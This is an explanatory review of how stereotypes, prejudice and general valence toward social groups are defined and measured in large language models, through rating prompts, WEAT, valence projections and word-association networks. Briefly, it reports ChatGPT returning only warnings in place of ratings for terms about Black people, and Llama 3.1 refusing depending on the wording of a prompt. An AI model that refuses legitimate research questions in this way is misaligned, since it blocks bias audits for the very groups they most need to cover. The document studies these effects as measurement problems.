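# General valence, stereotypes and prejudice-like attitudes toward social groups in large language models

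## What is the difference between a stereotype, a prejudice and a general valence?

Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, are programs that learn to predict the next word by training on very large collections of text. They also learn from what people write about one another, and come to link nurses with kindness and engineers with skill. Besides linking groups with single traits, a model can represent a whole group as good or bad, and researchers call this overall evaluation the group's general valence. It matters because organisations now use these models in hiring and health care, where an unfavourable picture of a group could hurt its members.

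Developers of large language models first train a base model, which only continues text. They then train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. This second stage, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and avoids offensive remarks. The assistant and the base model may describe the same group differently, so a finding about the assistant may not hold for the base model.

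### Stereotype, prejudice, discrimination

Most of these terms come from social psychology. A stereotype is a characteristic associated with a social group, such as "nurses are kind". *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) uses this broad definition, under which a stereotype can be positive or negative, true or false. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) instead defines stereotypes as incorrect beliefs, and prejudice as an unjustified emotional view of a group. The broad definition suits measurement better because researchers can count how often a model links "nurse" with "kind" without first determining how kind nurses are.

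Prejudice is a positive or negative evaluation of a group, or a feeling toward it. This definition includes fondness for one's own countrymen, although in everyday speech the word means hostility. Discrimination is treating people unfairly because of the group they belong to. If a landlord thinks students are noisy, that belief is a stereotype. Disliking students would be a prejudice, and turning a student away for either reason would be discrimination. The landlord may hold the belief and still like students, or dislike them without being able to name a fault.

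General valence is less specific than a stereotype or a prejudice. It is a group's position on a scale from bad to good, and it doesn't specify which traits put the group there or whether anybody feels anything toward the group. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, describe it as a measure of attitude or prejudice toward the group, though whether that description fits a machine is disputed.

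The word "attitude" causes some confusion because it is used in two ways. The review *Teachers’ Implicit Attitudes Toward Ethnic Minority Students* follows one usage, in which an attitude has a cognitive part, the stereotype, and an affective part, the prejudice. In the other usage, an attitude is just the evaluation, and stereotypes are separate from it. Experiments on how attitudes and stereotypes are related need the second sense, because in the first a stereotype is already part of the attitude.

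Knowing a stereotype is also different from endorsing it. Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, found that people high and low in prejudice knew the cultural stereotype equally well. Devine argued that the stereotype comes to mind automatically in everyone, and that less prejudiced people then suppress it. A person's knowledge of a stereotype is therefore poor evidence of how they feel about the group, and the same caution applies to a model trained on the culture's text.

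### Warmth and Competence

Social psychologists long treated prejudice as plain antipathy and took only unflattering stereotypes as signs of it. In 2002 Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues argued in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* that many stereotypes are mixed. Their Stereotype Content Model is based on the idea that people want to know what a stranger intends toward them and whether the stranger can carry it out. Judgements of intent make up the Warmth dimension, which covers friendliness and morality, and judgements of capability make up the Competence dimension, which covers ability and assertiveness. A group can be judged high on one and low on the other, and each combination has its own emotion. The groups below are the examples Fiske and colleagues gave for the United States at the time.

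| | Low Competence | High Competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High Warmth** | Pity, sympathy (elderly people, disabled people, housewives) | Pride, admiration (one's own group, close allies) |
| **Low Warmth** | Contempt, disgust, anger, resentment (welfare recipients, poor people) | Envy, jealousy (Asian people, Jewish people, rich people, feminists) |

The model also predicts that people will see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with their own as cold. Fiske and colleagues argue that mixed stereotypes, which combine warmth with incompetence or competence with coldness, serve dominant groups. Seeing a subordinate group as warm rewards it for staying in its place, and seeing a successful group as cold justifies resenting it. If this argument is right, a flattering trait is no evidence that prejudice is absent.

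In the first full study, 73 students and 38 other adults rated 23 groups on five-point scales, with words such as "sincere" and "good-natured" for Warmth and "intelligent" and "confident" for Competence. They were told to ignore their personal beliefs and rate how American society views each group. This reduces the pressure to look decent, but the ratings then describe how the raters perceive a culture rather than what they themselves think.

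Warmth in this model is a trait that people ascribe to a group, and Fiske and colleagues warn against mistaking it for warm feelings toward the group. Ratings of women show that people can like a group much more than they respect it. Earlier research that they review found that people rated women in general favourably, the "women are wonderful" effect, but mainly for communal qualities such as kindness and much less for competence. Fiske and colleagues suggest that raters asked about "women" pictured traditional homemakers, whom they saw as warm but not competent outside the home. A measure of general valence alone would have captured the favourable ratings and missed the condescension.

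### What people say when nobody supplies the traits

Rating scales let people answer only about the traits the researcher chose. In *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* (2022), Nicolas, Bai and Fiske let people answer in their own words. In their first study, 400 American participants each saw six groups from a pool of 43 and listed six characteristics for each group. The researchers sorted the answers with dictionaries, which are lists of words on one topic. For example, "amicable" counts as Sociability because it is on the Sociability list.

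They checked the result with word embeddings, a tool that recurs throughout research on bias in language models. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a program assigns to a word on the basis of the words that tend to occur around it. Older systems give each word one fixed vector, while current language models compute a new one for each context. To compare two vectors a and b, researchers usually take their cosine similarity:

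cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. "Liberal" and "democrat" score high because both often appear near words like "government", while "liberal" and "short" score lower. The same calculation can show whether a group's name is closer to pleasant or unpleasant words.

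The dictionaries covered 86.4 per cent of the free answers. The most common dimensions were the two facets of warmth, Morality (18.5 per cent of responses) and Sociability (16.2), and the two facets of competence, Ability (15.7) and Assertiveness (14.1). People also described groups by their Emotions, socioeconomic Status, Appearance, Health, political and religious Beliefs, Deviance (how unusual they are), Occupation, Geography, Family relations and links to other Social Groups. That makes about 14 dimensions, and Nicolas and Caliskan found the same ones in the answers of language models. The exact number matters little, since Nicolas and colleagues say the boundaries could be drawn differently and theirs is one of several possible taxonomies.

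The extra dimensions change our understanding of how people stereotype particular groups. General models of stereotyping had focused on how low in Warmth people rate the homeless. In free answers, words such as "sad" and "desperate" were much more common for that group.

### Direction, valence and representativeness

Free answers also let researchers separate three properties that a rating scale combines. Direction is where a stereotype falls on its dimension, from low (e.g. unfriendly) to high (e.g. friendly). Valence is how positive or negative the stereotype is. Representativeness is the share of a group's stereotypes that are about a given dimension, regardless of direction.

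Nicolas and colleagues give the example of a participant who describes a group as "friendly", "religious" and "liberal". Two of the three words are about Beliefs and one is about Sociability, so Beliefs is the more representative dimension. For direction, "friendly" scores +1 on Sociability. The high end of Beliefs stands for conservative and religious, so "religious" scores +1 and "liberal" scores −1, which average to zero. Valence is scored with separate dictionaries of positive and negative words, which give 0.73 for "friendly", −0.03 for "religious" and 0.10 for "liberal". The average valence of the two Beliefs words is therefore 0.035. This participant mostly described the group's beliefs, but on average placed them at neither end of the dimension and expressed almost no approval or disapproval of them.

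The distinction between direction and valence makes little practical difference for some dimensions. The two correlated above 0.73 for Sociability, Morality, Ability and Status, since it is nearly always better to be friendly than unfriendly, for example. The correlation was 0.41 for Assertiveness, because the high end includes both "confident" and "aggressive", and 0.03 for Beliefs. On average, Ability stereotypes leaned positive and Morality stereotypes leaned negative, while the answers as a whole were close to neutral.

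Representativeness needs its own measure because people can rate two groups alike but think of them differently. On rating scales, Americans gave nurses and doctors very similar scores, high on both Warmth and Competence. When they described the groups in their own words, they talked mostly about the Warmth of nurses and the Competence of doctors. An audit that compared only scale ratings would miss this difference. Similarly, Black and Asian people both received middling ratings on the two dimensions, but free descriptions focused more on Warmth for Black people and more on Competence for Asian people.

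A trait counts for more in the overall evaluation of a group when it is what comes to mind about that group. In a third study, 402 participants described groups drawn from a pool of 87, rated them on scales, and then reported how society views each group in general, from very negatively to very positively. The standardised coefficient linking rated Competence to the overall evaluation was 0.18 when none of a participant's three free answers concerned Competence and 0.32 when all three did. For Warmth, the coefficients were 0.34 and 0.43. This interaction is small, and for Warmth it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), although a replication gave much the same pattern.

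The study also gives a rough estimate of how closely trait content and general valence are related in people. Ratings of Warmth, Competence, Beliefs and Status explained 47.5 per cent of the variation in the overall evaluations, and adding all the information that the embeddings captured from the free answers raised this to 54.5 per cent. Some of the remaining variation is surely noise, since each evaluation was one answer on a five-point scale. Even so, the result is consistent with general valence depending heavily on trait content without being fully determined by it. Participants were again reporting how they thought society evaluates the groups, so the figures cannot show how far stereotypes account for personal feeling.

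One of the less common dimensions can add information to the overall evaluation when predicting a specific decision. In a fourth study, participants said how far they would prioritise various groups for an early covid vaccine. They gave slightly higher priority to groups whose free descriptions focused on Health (a standardised coefficient of 0.05), but their ratings of how healthy the groups were made no detectable difference.

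### How far attitudes and stereotypes separate in people

Studies that ask people for their views give mixed evidence on whether liking a group goes with holding positive stereotypes about it. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) review this evidence in *The ‘Conceptual Distance Effect’ in the Causal Effects Under Experimental Manipulation*. In one older study, people who liked African Americans more also credited them with more good traits and fewer bad ones. But White Americans have called Asian Americans intelligent while evaluating them negatively, and people report liking older people while believing that their minds and bodies are in decline.

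Self-reports can be unreliable because, as *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* explains, people may hide their views or want to look good even to themselves, and they have limited access to their own minds. Psychologists therefore distinguish explicit measures, which use direct questions, from implicit measures, which use an indirect task to infer associations. The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a computer sorting task with two response keys.

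Amodio and Devine (2006), in *Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Race Bias*, used a version with five blocks. Participants first sort faces, pressing the left key for Black and the right key for White. Next they sort words, left for unpleasant and right for pleasant. The third block mixes the tasks, so that Black faces share a key with unpleasant words and White faces with pleasant ones. In the fourth block the faces swap keys, and the fifth mixes the tasks again, now with Black faces and pleasant words on the same key. People who associate White more readily with good will be slower in the fifth block than in the third. The score is

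D = (mean time in block five − mean time in block three) / pooled standard deviation of the times

A positive D indicates a preference for one group over the other, but not whether a person evaluates either group negatively in absolute terms.

Researchers disagree about how much an individual's score means. *Biased by our imaginings* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.24 between implicit and explicit attitudes, and critics attribute much of the variation in scores to measurement error. But *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) pooled 217 research reports covering 36,071 people and found significant correlations between implicit measures and behaviour toward groups.

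Amodio and Devine tested whether implicit evaluation and implicit stereotyping are separate. In addition to the test just described, they used a second one that replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with "mental" words (math, brainy, scientist) and "physical" words (athletic, dance, basketball). Among 151 White American students, both tests showed bias on average, with mean scores of 0.51 for evaluation and 0.17 for stereotyping, but a student's score on one test was practically unrelated to their score on the other (r = 0.06).

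Scores on the tests also correlated with different behaviours. In one follow-up, students with higher stereotyping scores rated the Black author of an essay as lazier, less intelligent and less honest. Those with higher evaluation scores tended to be less keen to have him as a friend, though this effect did not reach statistical significance. In another follow-up, 21 students expected to work with a Black partner. Stereotyping scores predicted how much better they expected him to do at sports trivia than at mathematics, while evaluation scores predicted how many chairs away from his coat and backpack they sat.

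The behavioural samples were tiny, and several of the key effects were close to the threshold of significance. The choice of stereotype is a more important limitation. Amodio and Devine had tried word sets for "poor", "hostile" and "lazy" but dropped them because those stereotypes were too closely tied to evaluation to be tested separately from it. This was reasonable, but it means they showed independence from evaluation only for a stereotype chosen for its near-neutral content, while most common stereotypes of Black Americans are plainly negative.

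Other work on implicit measures finds stereotypes and evaluations much more closely linked. In 1997 Wittenbrink, Judd and Park showed White Americans the word BLACK or WHITE outside conscious awareness and then timed how fast they recognised other words. BLACK sped up recognition of negative stereotypic words more than positive ones, and WHITE did the reverse, so stereotypes and evaluations were activated together. In *Implicit Stereotypes Reflect Implicit Attitudes* (2017), Kurdi, Ryan and Banaji report that White Americans taking an IAT linked "athletic" with White and "wimpy" with Black, contrary to a stereotype they all likely knew. This differs from Amodio and Devine's result, probably because Amodio and Devine contrasted "physical" with "mental", two fairly favourable categories, whereas "wimpy" is an insult, so participants' responses followed their evaluations of the groups rather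 than the stereotype. Later correlational, experimental and archival studies by Kurdi and co-workers also found implicit attitudes and beliefs tightly connected. They suggest that the separations seen in self-reports may come from deliberate judgement, such as reflecting that a group can be likeable and still bad at something.

Yang and colleagues reconcile these results by proposing that the link is strong when the trait is close in meaning to "good" or "bad" and weak otherwise. They first asked 71 Chinese students to pick trait words for invented groups presented as good or bad. For a bad group, the odds of choosing a word about morality were 6.5 times the odds of choosing one about competence, and the odds for warmth were 5.1 times those for competence. For a good group, both ratios were about two.

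They then taught other students to like or dislike the inhabitants of made-up planets by pairing their names with pleasant or unpleasant pictures. On a five-point scale, the liked group scored 4.15 for warmth and the disliked group 2.50. The scores were 3.88 and 2.79 for morality, but 3.44 and 3.45 for competence. In further experiments, participants learned that a group had good or bad traits, and their attitudes toward it were measured afterwards. All three kinds of trait shifted attitudes, warmth most and competence least. Learning that a group was competent therefore made participants like it somewhat more, but learning to like a group did not make them rate it as more competent. The later experiments had only about 20 students in each group, and people may reason more simply about aliens with no history than about real social groups.

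## How is a model's general valence toward a group measured?

Researchers have adapted both explicit and implicit measures from psychology to language models. They can also examine the vectors a model computes for a group's name, a method with no equivalent in psychology. These methods measure different things, so the results for a group can be positive by one method and negative by another.

### Asking the model for a number

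The simplest method is to ask the model for a valence rating. Nicolas and Caliskan asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in June 2024, "In general, how does American society view people who are", followed by the name of a group. The model had to reply with a single number from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The researchers used a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, to tell the model to answer as most people in American society would. They also set the temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero so that it would give its most probable answer.

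This question is about American society rather than the model. Taken literally, the answers are reports of public opinion, though Nicolas and Caliskan call them the model's "internal" valence. A model that knew American attitudes accurately would give a despised group a low rating even if it treated that group no worse in other tasks. Devine found the same gap in people, who can know a stereotype without endorsing it.

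Nicolas and Caliskan used this wording because more direct prompts drew more warnings from ChatGPT, and because research on people shows that answers about cultural views still predict discriminatory intent. The model's ratings can also be compared with people's, since 1,790 American residents answered nearly the same question. About 11 of them rated each term.

Even so, the model returned only warnings for the terms in the "Black" category, so the researchers had to drop that category from their ChatGPT analyses. Refusals like this are worse than ordinary missing data because they are most likely for the groups an audit most needs to cover.

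Small changes of wording can decide whether a model answers at all. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of people and asked whether each description fitted common expectations, contradicted them or could not be evaluated. They then told the models to reconsider, using two instructions that meant much the same. Llama 3.1 refused questions about intelligence after one instruction and answered them after the other. Qwen2.5 moved 90 per cent of its answers from the biased options to the neutral one. The task was multiple choice, not a valence rating, but a model that switches to the neutral option here could also answer 3 for every group. An auditor could not tell from those ratings whether the model represented all groups alike or was just being cautious.

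Ratings can also bunch at one value because the scale is coarse. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to rating one group 3 and 0.45 to rating it 4, while for another group it assigns 0.55 to a 3 and 0.45 to a 2. At temperature zero both groups get a 3, although their probability-weighted averages are 3.45 and 2.55. Researchers can use those averages if the developer discloses the probabilities, or they can ask the model to compare groups two at a time.

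### The Word Embedding Association Test

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan devised an indirect measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It follows the logic of the Implicit Association Test but replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors. The researcher needs four lists of words. X and Y stand for two groups, for example first names common among European Americans and among African Americans. A contains pleasant words and B unpleasant ones. Each name w first gets a score of its own:

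s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The score is positive if the name's vector is closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The test then compares the two groups:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the names between X and Y and counts how often the shuffled lists differ at least as much as the real ones. In the original study, European American names were closer to the pleasant words than African American names were.

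Like a score on the Implicit Association Test, d only compares two groups. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, use a single-category version that gives any word w a score without a rival group:

d(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

The zero point depends on which pleasant and unpleasant words are used, so a score of zero means that a model is neutral about a group only relative to those words.

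The usual lists of pleasant and unpleasant words have 25 words each, which Caliskan and co-workers took from research on people. Some, such as "sunrise" and "vomit", have little to do with social groups. But the pleasant list also includes "honest", "loyal" and "diploma", and the unpleasant list includes "poverty", "jail" and "sickness". These words belong to stereotype dimensions such as Morality, Status and Health. If a model strongly associates a group with being poor, the group's vector will probably lie near "poverty", and the test will count this as unpleasantness even if nobody in the training text expressed dislike of the group. So when a study tests whether valence follows stereotype content, its measure of valence already includes some of that content.

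Researchers check whether such scores capture pleasantness by comparing them with human word norms, which are lists of ordinary words that people have rated. *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* (Toney and Caliskan, 2021) turned this check into a standard procedure called ValNorm, which computes the single-category score of every word on a list and correlates the scores with the human ratings. The correlation reached 0.88 for older embeddings with fixed vectors.

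A given correlation is more impressive with some word lists than with others. Bellezza's list, a common choice, has 399 words that college students rated from 1 to 5, and most are either very pleasant or very unpleasant. Warriner's list has 13,915 words, including many with middling ratings, and correlations with it are usually lower.

Toney and Caliskan also found that the valence of words unrelated to social groups was stable across seven languages and 200 years, while gender stereotypes varied by language. Human norms are therefore a reliable standard for a word like "sunrise", but there may be no such standard for the name of a group, because the people who wrote the text disagreed about the group.

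### Projecting a group onto a line from unpleasant to pleasant

A valence projection starts from the same vectors but first turns the two word lists into one direction. Nicolas and Caliskan used this method with SBERT, a model that converts a word or sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They averaged the vectors of the positive words, averaged those of the negative words, and subtracted the second average from the first:

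v = mean vector of the positive words − mean vector of the negative words

The valence of a group term g is then cos(g, v). If all the word vectors have length one, this projection equals the numerator of the single-category test divided by a constant, so the projection and the numerator rank groups in the same order. The projection needs no prompt, so the model cannot refuse.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how a projection can disagree with a rating. Let the average pleasant vector be (4, 3) and the average unpleasant vector (1, −1). The difference v is (3, 4), which has length 5. Suppose the vector for "hospice nurses" is (3, −4) and the vector for "lottery winners" is (5, 0), both also of length 5. The projections are

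hospice nurses: (3 × 3 + (−4) × 4) / (5 × 5) = −7/25 = −0.28

lottery winners: (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.60

Now suppose the same model answers 5 for hospice nurses and 3 for lottery winners when asked how American society views the two groups.

| | Valence rating | Valence projection |
|---|---|---|
| Hospice nurses | 5 | −0.28 |
| Lottery winners | 3 | 0.60 |

Both methods worked as intended. The model's answer that Americans admire hospice nurses is plausible. Its vector for hospice nurses reflects the words that surround the term in text, which include "death" and "grief". The standard word lists classify those two words as unpleasant and "lucky" as pleasant.

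### Why plain cosine fails in newer models

Current language models compute a word's vector in stages, called layers, and each layer mixes in more information from the surrounding text. In the upper layers, plain cosine similarity becomes a poor guide to meaning. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports this problem in three early models and finds that in the last layer of one of them, OpenAI's GPT-2, two randomly chosen words have an almost perfect cosine similarity on average.

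If every vector in the invented example had a third entry of 100, "lottery winners" would become (5, 0, 100). Its cosine would be 0.9995 with the average pleasant vector and 0.9992 with the average unpleasant vector. The entries that carry pleasantness are unchanged, but the shared entry dominates both cosines and makes them almost equal. A constant entry would do limited harm, since it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. In real models, the large entries vary from word to word, and that variation can outweigh the differences in pleasantness.

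Wolfe and Caliskan traced the problem in GPT-2 to 8 of the 768 entries in the top layer's vectors, which made up more than 80 per cent of a vector's length. These entries seem to hold grammatical information about the sentence that helps the model predict the next word. When Wolfe and Caliskan removed the eight directions along which the vectors varied most, the correlation with Bellezza's norms rose from 0.32 to 0.76, and eight of ten association tests showed stronger stereotypical biases. However, the researcher must decide how many directions to remove, and some of the bias scores, especially those for names, changed with that number.

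Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, avoid removing anything. They train a linear classifier, a program that looks for a flat boundary between two sets of points, to separate the 25 pleasant words from the 25 unpleasant ones. The classifier learns a weight for each entry of the vector. Entries that do not help to tell pleasant from unpleasant words tend to get little weight, however large they are. The list of weights, u, points from the unpleasant side of the boundary to the pleasant side and serves as the valence direction. The score of any vector g is

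S(g, u) = (g · u) / (u · u)

In the top layer of GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3, these scores correlated at 0.81 with Bellezza's norms, compared with 0.56 for the cosine method. The classifier also did better than the cosine method in the top layers of the other four models that Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues tested, but in RoBERTa its correlation was still only 0.48, compared with 0.33.

The comparison with norms is essential because it tests the classifier on words it has not seen. Success on the 50 words it was trained on is little evidence that it has found pleasantness. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 25 words from any other 25, including two lists drawn at random.

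### From words to people

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues did not project the names of groups. They placed the names in front of the word "person" and measured how the vector for "person" moved. Each sentence strung together one word from each of twelve pairs, such as young or old, affluent or destitute, and male or female. This produced 4,096 descriptions, with each word in half of them. To compare "affluent" with "destitute", they calculated

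d = (mean S with "affluent" − mean S with "destitute") / standard deviation of S over both sets

Averaged over five models, the largest differences in pleasantness were between "cisgender" and "transgender" (0.60), "affluent" and "destitute" (0.48), and "heterosexual" and "homosexual" (0.42). The first word in each pair was more pleasant.

The pair "smart" and "stupid", one of the twelve, tests the method, because "smart" is the more pleasant word and a smart person should therefore score higher than a stupid one. ALBERT and T5 showed no significant difference (0.02 and −0.01), even though T5's valence direction correlated at 0.83 with human norms. So a direction that works for single words can miss an adjective's effect on "person" in a string of twelve words. The very large differences for gender identity came from ALBERT (1.34) and RoBERTa (1.22), while the other three models gave 0.24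 or less. RoBERTa's figure deserves less trust because its valence direction matched the human norms least closely.

Some results may reflect how people write rather than how they evaluate groups. For example, GPT-Neo rated "white" slightly below "black" (−0.12). Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that English treats white as the default, so writers seldom specify that a person is white. They kept the twelve words in a fixed order because testing every order would have required about two trillion sentences, so the results don't show how much the order matters.

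### Scoring what a model associates with a group

Projections require access to a model's vectors, which companies usually withhold for their leading models, but free associations require only the model's answers. A researcher asks the model for words it associates with a group, then looks up human ratings of how pleasant those words are. This way, the model never has to rate the group directly.

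Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, look beyond a group's immediate associations. They started with a dataset in which people gave three responses to each of about 12,000 cue words, with 100 repetitions per cue. A matching dataset contains the responses of three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku, to the same cues. For people and for each model, they built a network that links every cue to its responses and weights each link by how many times that response was given. They deleted links that occurred only once.

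They then simulated what happens in memory when someone hears a word. They gave one word, such as "Christian", some activation and let it spread through the network. At each step, a word keeps half its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the link weights. If a word with 100 units has two neighbours, with link weights of 30 and 20, it keeps 50 units and passes on 30 and 20. Each word's final activation level shows how strongly it is associated with the starting word. Earlier research had found that these levels correlate with how quickly people recognise a word after seeing a related one.

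In the last step, Abramski and colleagues took valence ratings from a lexicon in which people scored words from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) describes one such lexicon, the NRC VAD Lexicon, which has more than 20,000 English words. For each group, Abramski and colleagues used a regression to test whether words with higher activation tended to have higher valence ratings. A positive coefficient means that the group leads to pleasant words more than the other groups in the comparison do.

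| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Buddhist and Christian more positive, Jewish neutral, atheist and Muslim more negative | Christian positive in all three, Muslim more positive and Buddhist less positive than in people; Mistral and Llama 3 put Muslim above Christian |
| Ethnicity | European most positive, African much the most negative | African more negative in all three, but European not the most positive |
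| Sexual orientation | Almost no difference | Differences in all three; Llama 3 more positive about lesbian and gay, more negative about bisexual |

The models differed more than people did in how they represented religions, while for ethnicity people differed at least as much as the models. People and models went through the same procedure, so these comparisons are fairer than comparing a WEAT score with an Implicit Association Test score. Those two scores measure different things in different units.

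Abramski and colleagues suggest that post-training may have overcorrected the models' view of Muslims and of gay and lesbian people. That would fit the pattern, but they did not compare the models with their base versions, so the differences could also come from the training text. The unfavourable result for "African" appears in people and in all three models, which makes it more likely that it comes from widely shared associations. Even then, those associations could reflect contempt for Africans or frequent talk of famine and war, and a network does not show which.

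The method has trouble with words that have several senses, because each spelling has only one place in the network. Abramski and colleagues give the examples of "black" and "white", which are also colours. The problem probably affects their comparison of sexual orientations too, because "straight" also describes roads and answers. They also had to adjust the activation levels because some words have many more links than others. Two common adjustments gave similar results for valence but different results in a related test of emotions toward American political parties. For that test, they kept the version that agreed better with a theory of emotion. Their human sample was mostly from English-speaking countries, so it is a benchmark for Western attitudes only.

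Other association tasks restrict the model's answers. In the LLM Word Association Test, for instance, the model assigns each word on a list to one of two names.

### How far the checks on ordinary words reach

More recent studies confirm that models have a direction for pleasantness that matches human judgement well. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between words' projections onto this direction and human ratings from a lexicon of 44,728 words. With the same method, the correlation for arousal, or how exciting a word is, was only 0.23, perhaps because arousal depends more on the situation.

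*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports two controls for a valence direction derived from nine emotional stories. The direction separated positive from negative sentences well above chance. When nonsense words replaced the meaningful words in the stories but the grammar stayed the same, the resulting direction performed at chance. Random directions did no better, and their correlation with word norms was only about 0.10. The original direction therefore depends on what the words mean, and a randomly chosen direction is unlikely to match it.

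*Emo-H2A* (2026) found that, in six models, agreement with human ratings was unstable when the direction was based on few seed words, improved as more were added, and levelled off at around 50. The usual lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words are at or below that point, so a bias score based on them could change if a researcher swapped a few words.

A word's measured valence also depends on the sentence around it. Wolfe and Caliskan compared GPT-2's vectors for words in a bland sentence ("This is" followed by the word) with its vectors for the same words in a sentence whose tone clashed with the word, such as one saying it is very pleasant to think of something horrible. Near the top of the model, the correlation with human ratings was 0.76 in the bland sentence and 0.55 in the clashing one. A comparison between groups is therefore only fair if each group's name is tested in the same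 sentence, and even then a different sentence might give a different gap.

Valence is also harder to measure for groups whose names are rare words. Models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and they usually split rare words into several. Wolfe and Caliskan divided Warriner's words into those that GPT-2 keeps whole and those that it splits. The correlation with human ratings was already 0.70 in the initial layer for whole words, but peaked at 0.46, in the eighth layer, for split words.

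When a word is split, the researcher must also choose which fragment's vector to use. Zhang and colleagues, who use the classifier projection to study how models revise biased answers, compared the options on Bellezza's list. In Llama 3, the correlation was 0.86 using the last fragment and 0.41 using the first. The last fragment should do better because the model processes text from left to right, so only that fragment's vector can reflect the whole word. In Qwen2.5, even the last fragment gave a correlation of only 0.75.

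Most checks provide little evidence about rare names. The words in the *Emo-H2A* test were all single tokens, and most words on Bellezza's list are common. Groups with unusual names are more likely to have poor vectors, which can be mistaken for low or high valence. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues tried to pair words of similar frequency for this reason, but they found no good match for "transgender". "Cisgender" was only about a twentieth as common in English books, so part of the difference between the two may come from how rarely "cisgender" appeared in the models' training data.

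## Does general valence follow from the content of a model's stereotypes?

A model may rate a group low only because it associates the group with bad traits. The group's stereotypes would then predict the rating, and researchers would not need to measure general valence separately. But the rating could also be partly independent of the traits, so that two groups with equally flattering stereotypes get different ratings. In people, traits predict the overall evaluation well but not completely. Two 2024 studies by Nicolas and Caliskan allow the same comparison for language models. They used chatbots and open models that are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on a model from 2025 or 2026.

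### Warmth and Competence

In the study that measured valence by both rating and projection, Nicolas and Caliskan collected 1,366 terms for 87 groups that stand out in American society, such as nurses, Muslims and rich people. The terms included synonyms, singular and plural forms, and slurs. GPT-3.5 rated the valence of each term from 1 to 5. Given another prompt, it listed 50 single words that most Americans would think describe the group. The researchers then scored the lists with the same dictionaries they use for people's free answers.

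Suppose 10 of a group's 50 words are about Warmth, 8 of them at the high end ("sociable") and 2 at the low end ("unfriendly"). Then the representativeness of Warmth is 10/50 = 0.20, and its direction is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60.

SBERT cannot answer questions, so the researchers instead took the 50 words whose vectors were closest to that of the group's term, out of a list of 27,075. They left out words with a cosine similarity to the term above 0.7, which were mostly synonyms. The outcome for SBERT was the valence projection.

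For each model, they fitted three regressions, each with more predictors than the last. The table gives the share of variation in general valence that the predictors explained.

| Predictors | GPT-3.5 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of Warmth and Competence | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| The same, plus representativeness | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| The same, plus the interaction of the two | 31.6% | 33.7% |

An interaction allows the effect of direction to depend on representativeness. With the published coefficients for GPT-3.5, the effect of Warmth direction on the rating is

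effect = −0.079 + 1.700 × representativeness of Warmth

For Competence, the two numbers are −0.032 and 0.599. The effect is the change in the rating, in points on the five-point scale, when direction rises by 1, which is half the distance from wholly cold to wholly warm.

| Share of the words about the dimension | Effect of Warmth direction | Effect of Competence direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
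| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

If a tenth of the words describing a group are about Warmth, whether those words are warm or cold barely affects the group's rating. If four tenths are, changing them from all cold to all warm raises the rating by 1.2 points.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the interaction term is the surplus of warm words over cold ones as a share of the whole list. In the example above, direction times representativeness is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, which is also (8 − 2)/50. With the interaction term in the regression for GPT-3.5, direction had no significant effect of its own on either dimension. In other words, GPT-3.5 rated groups higher when its lists contained more friendly, moral and capable words than unfriendly, immoral and incapable ones.

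Noise probably makes the interaction steeper too. When Warmth has a share of 0.1, its direction is an average over at most five words, and a predictor measured so imprecisely will show a weak effect even if the true effect is strong. The research on people avoided this problem by measuring direction with separate rating scales, and it found a much smaller interaction.

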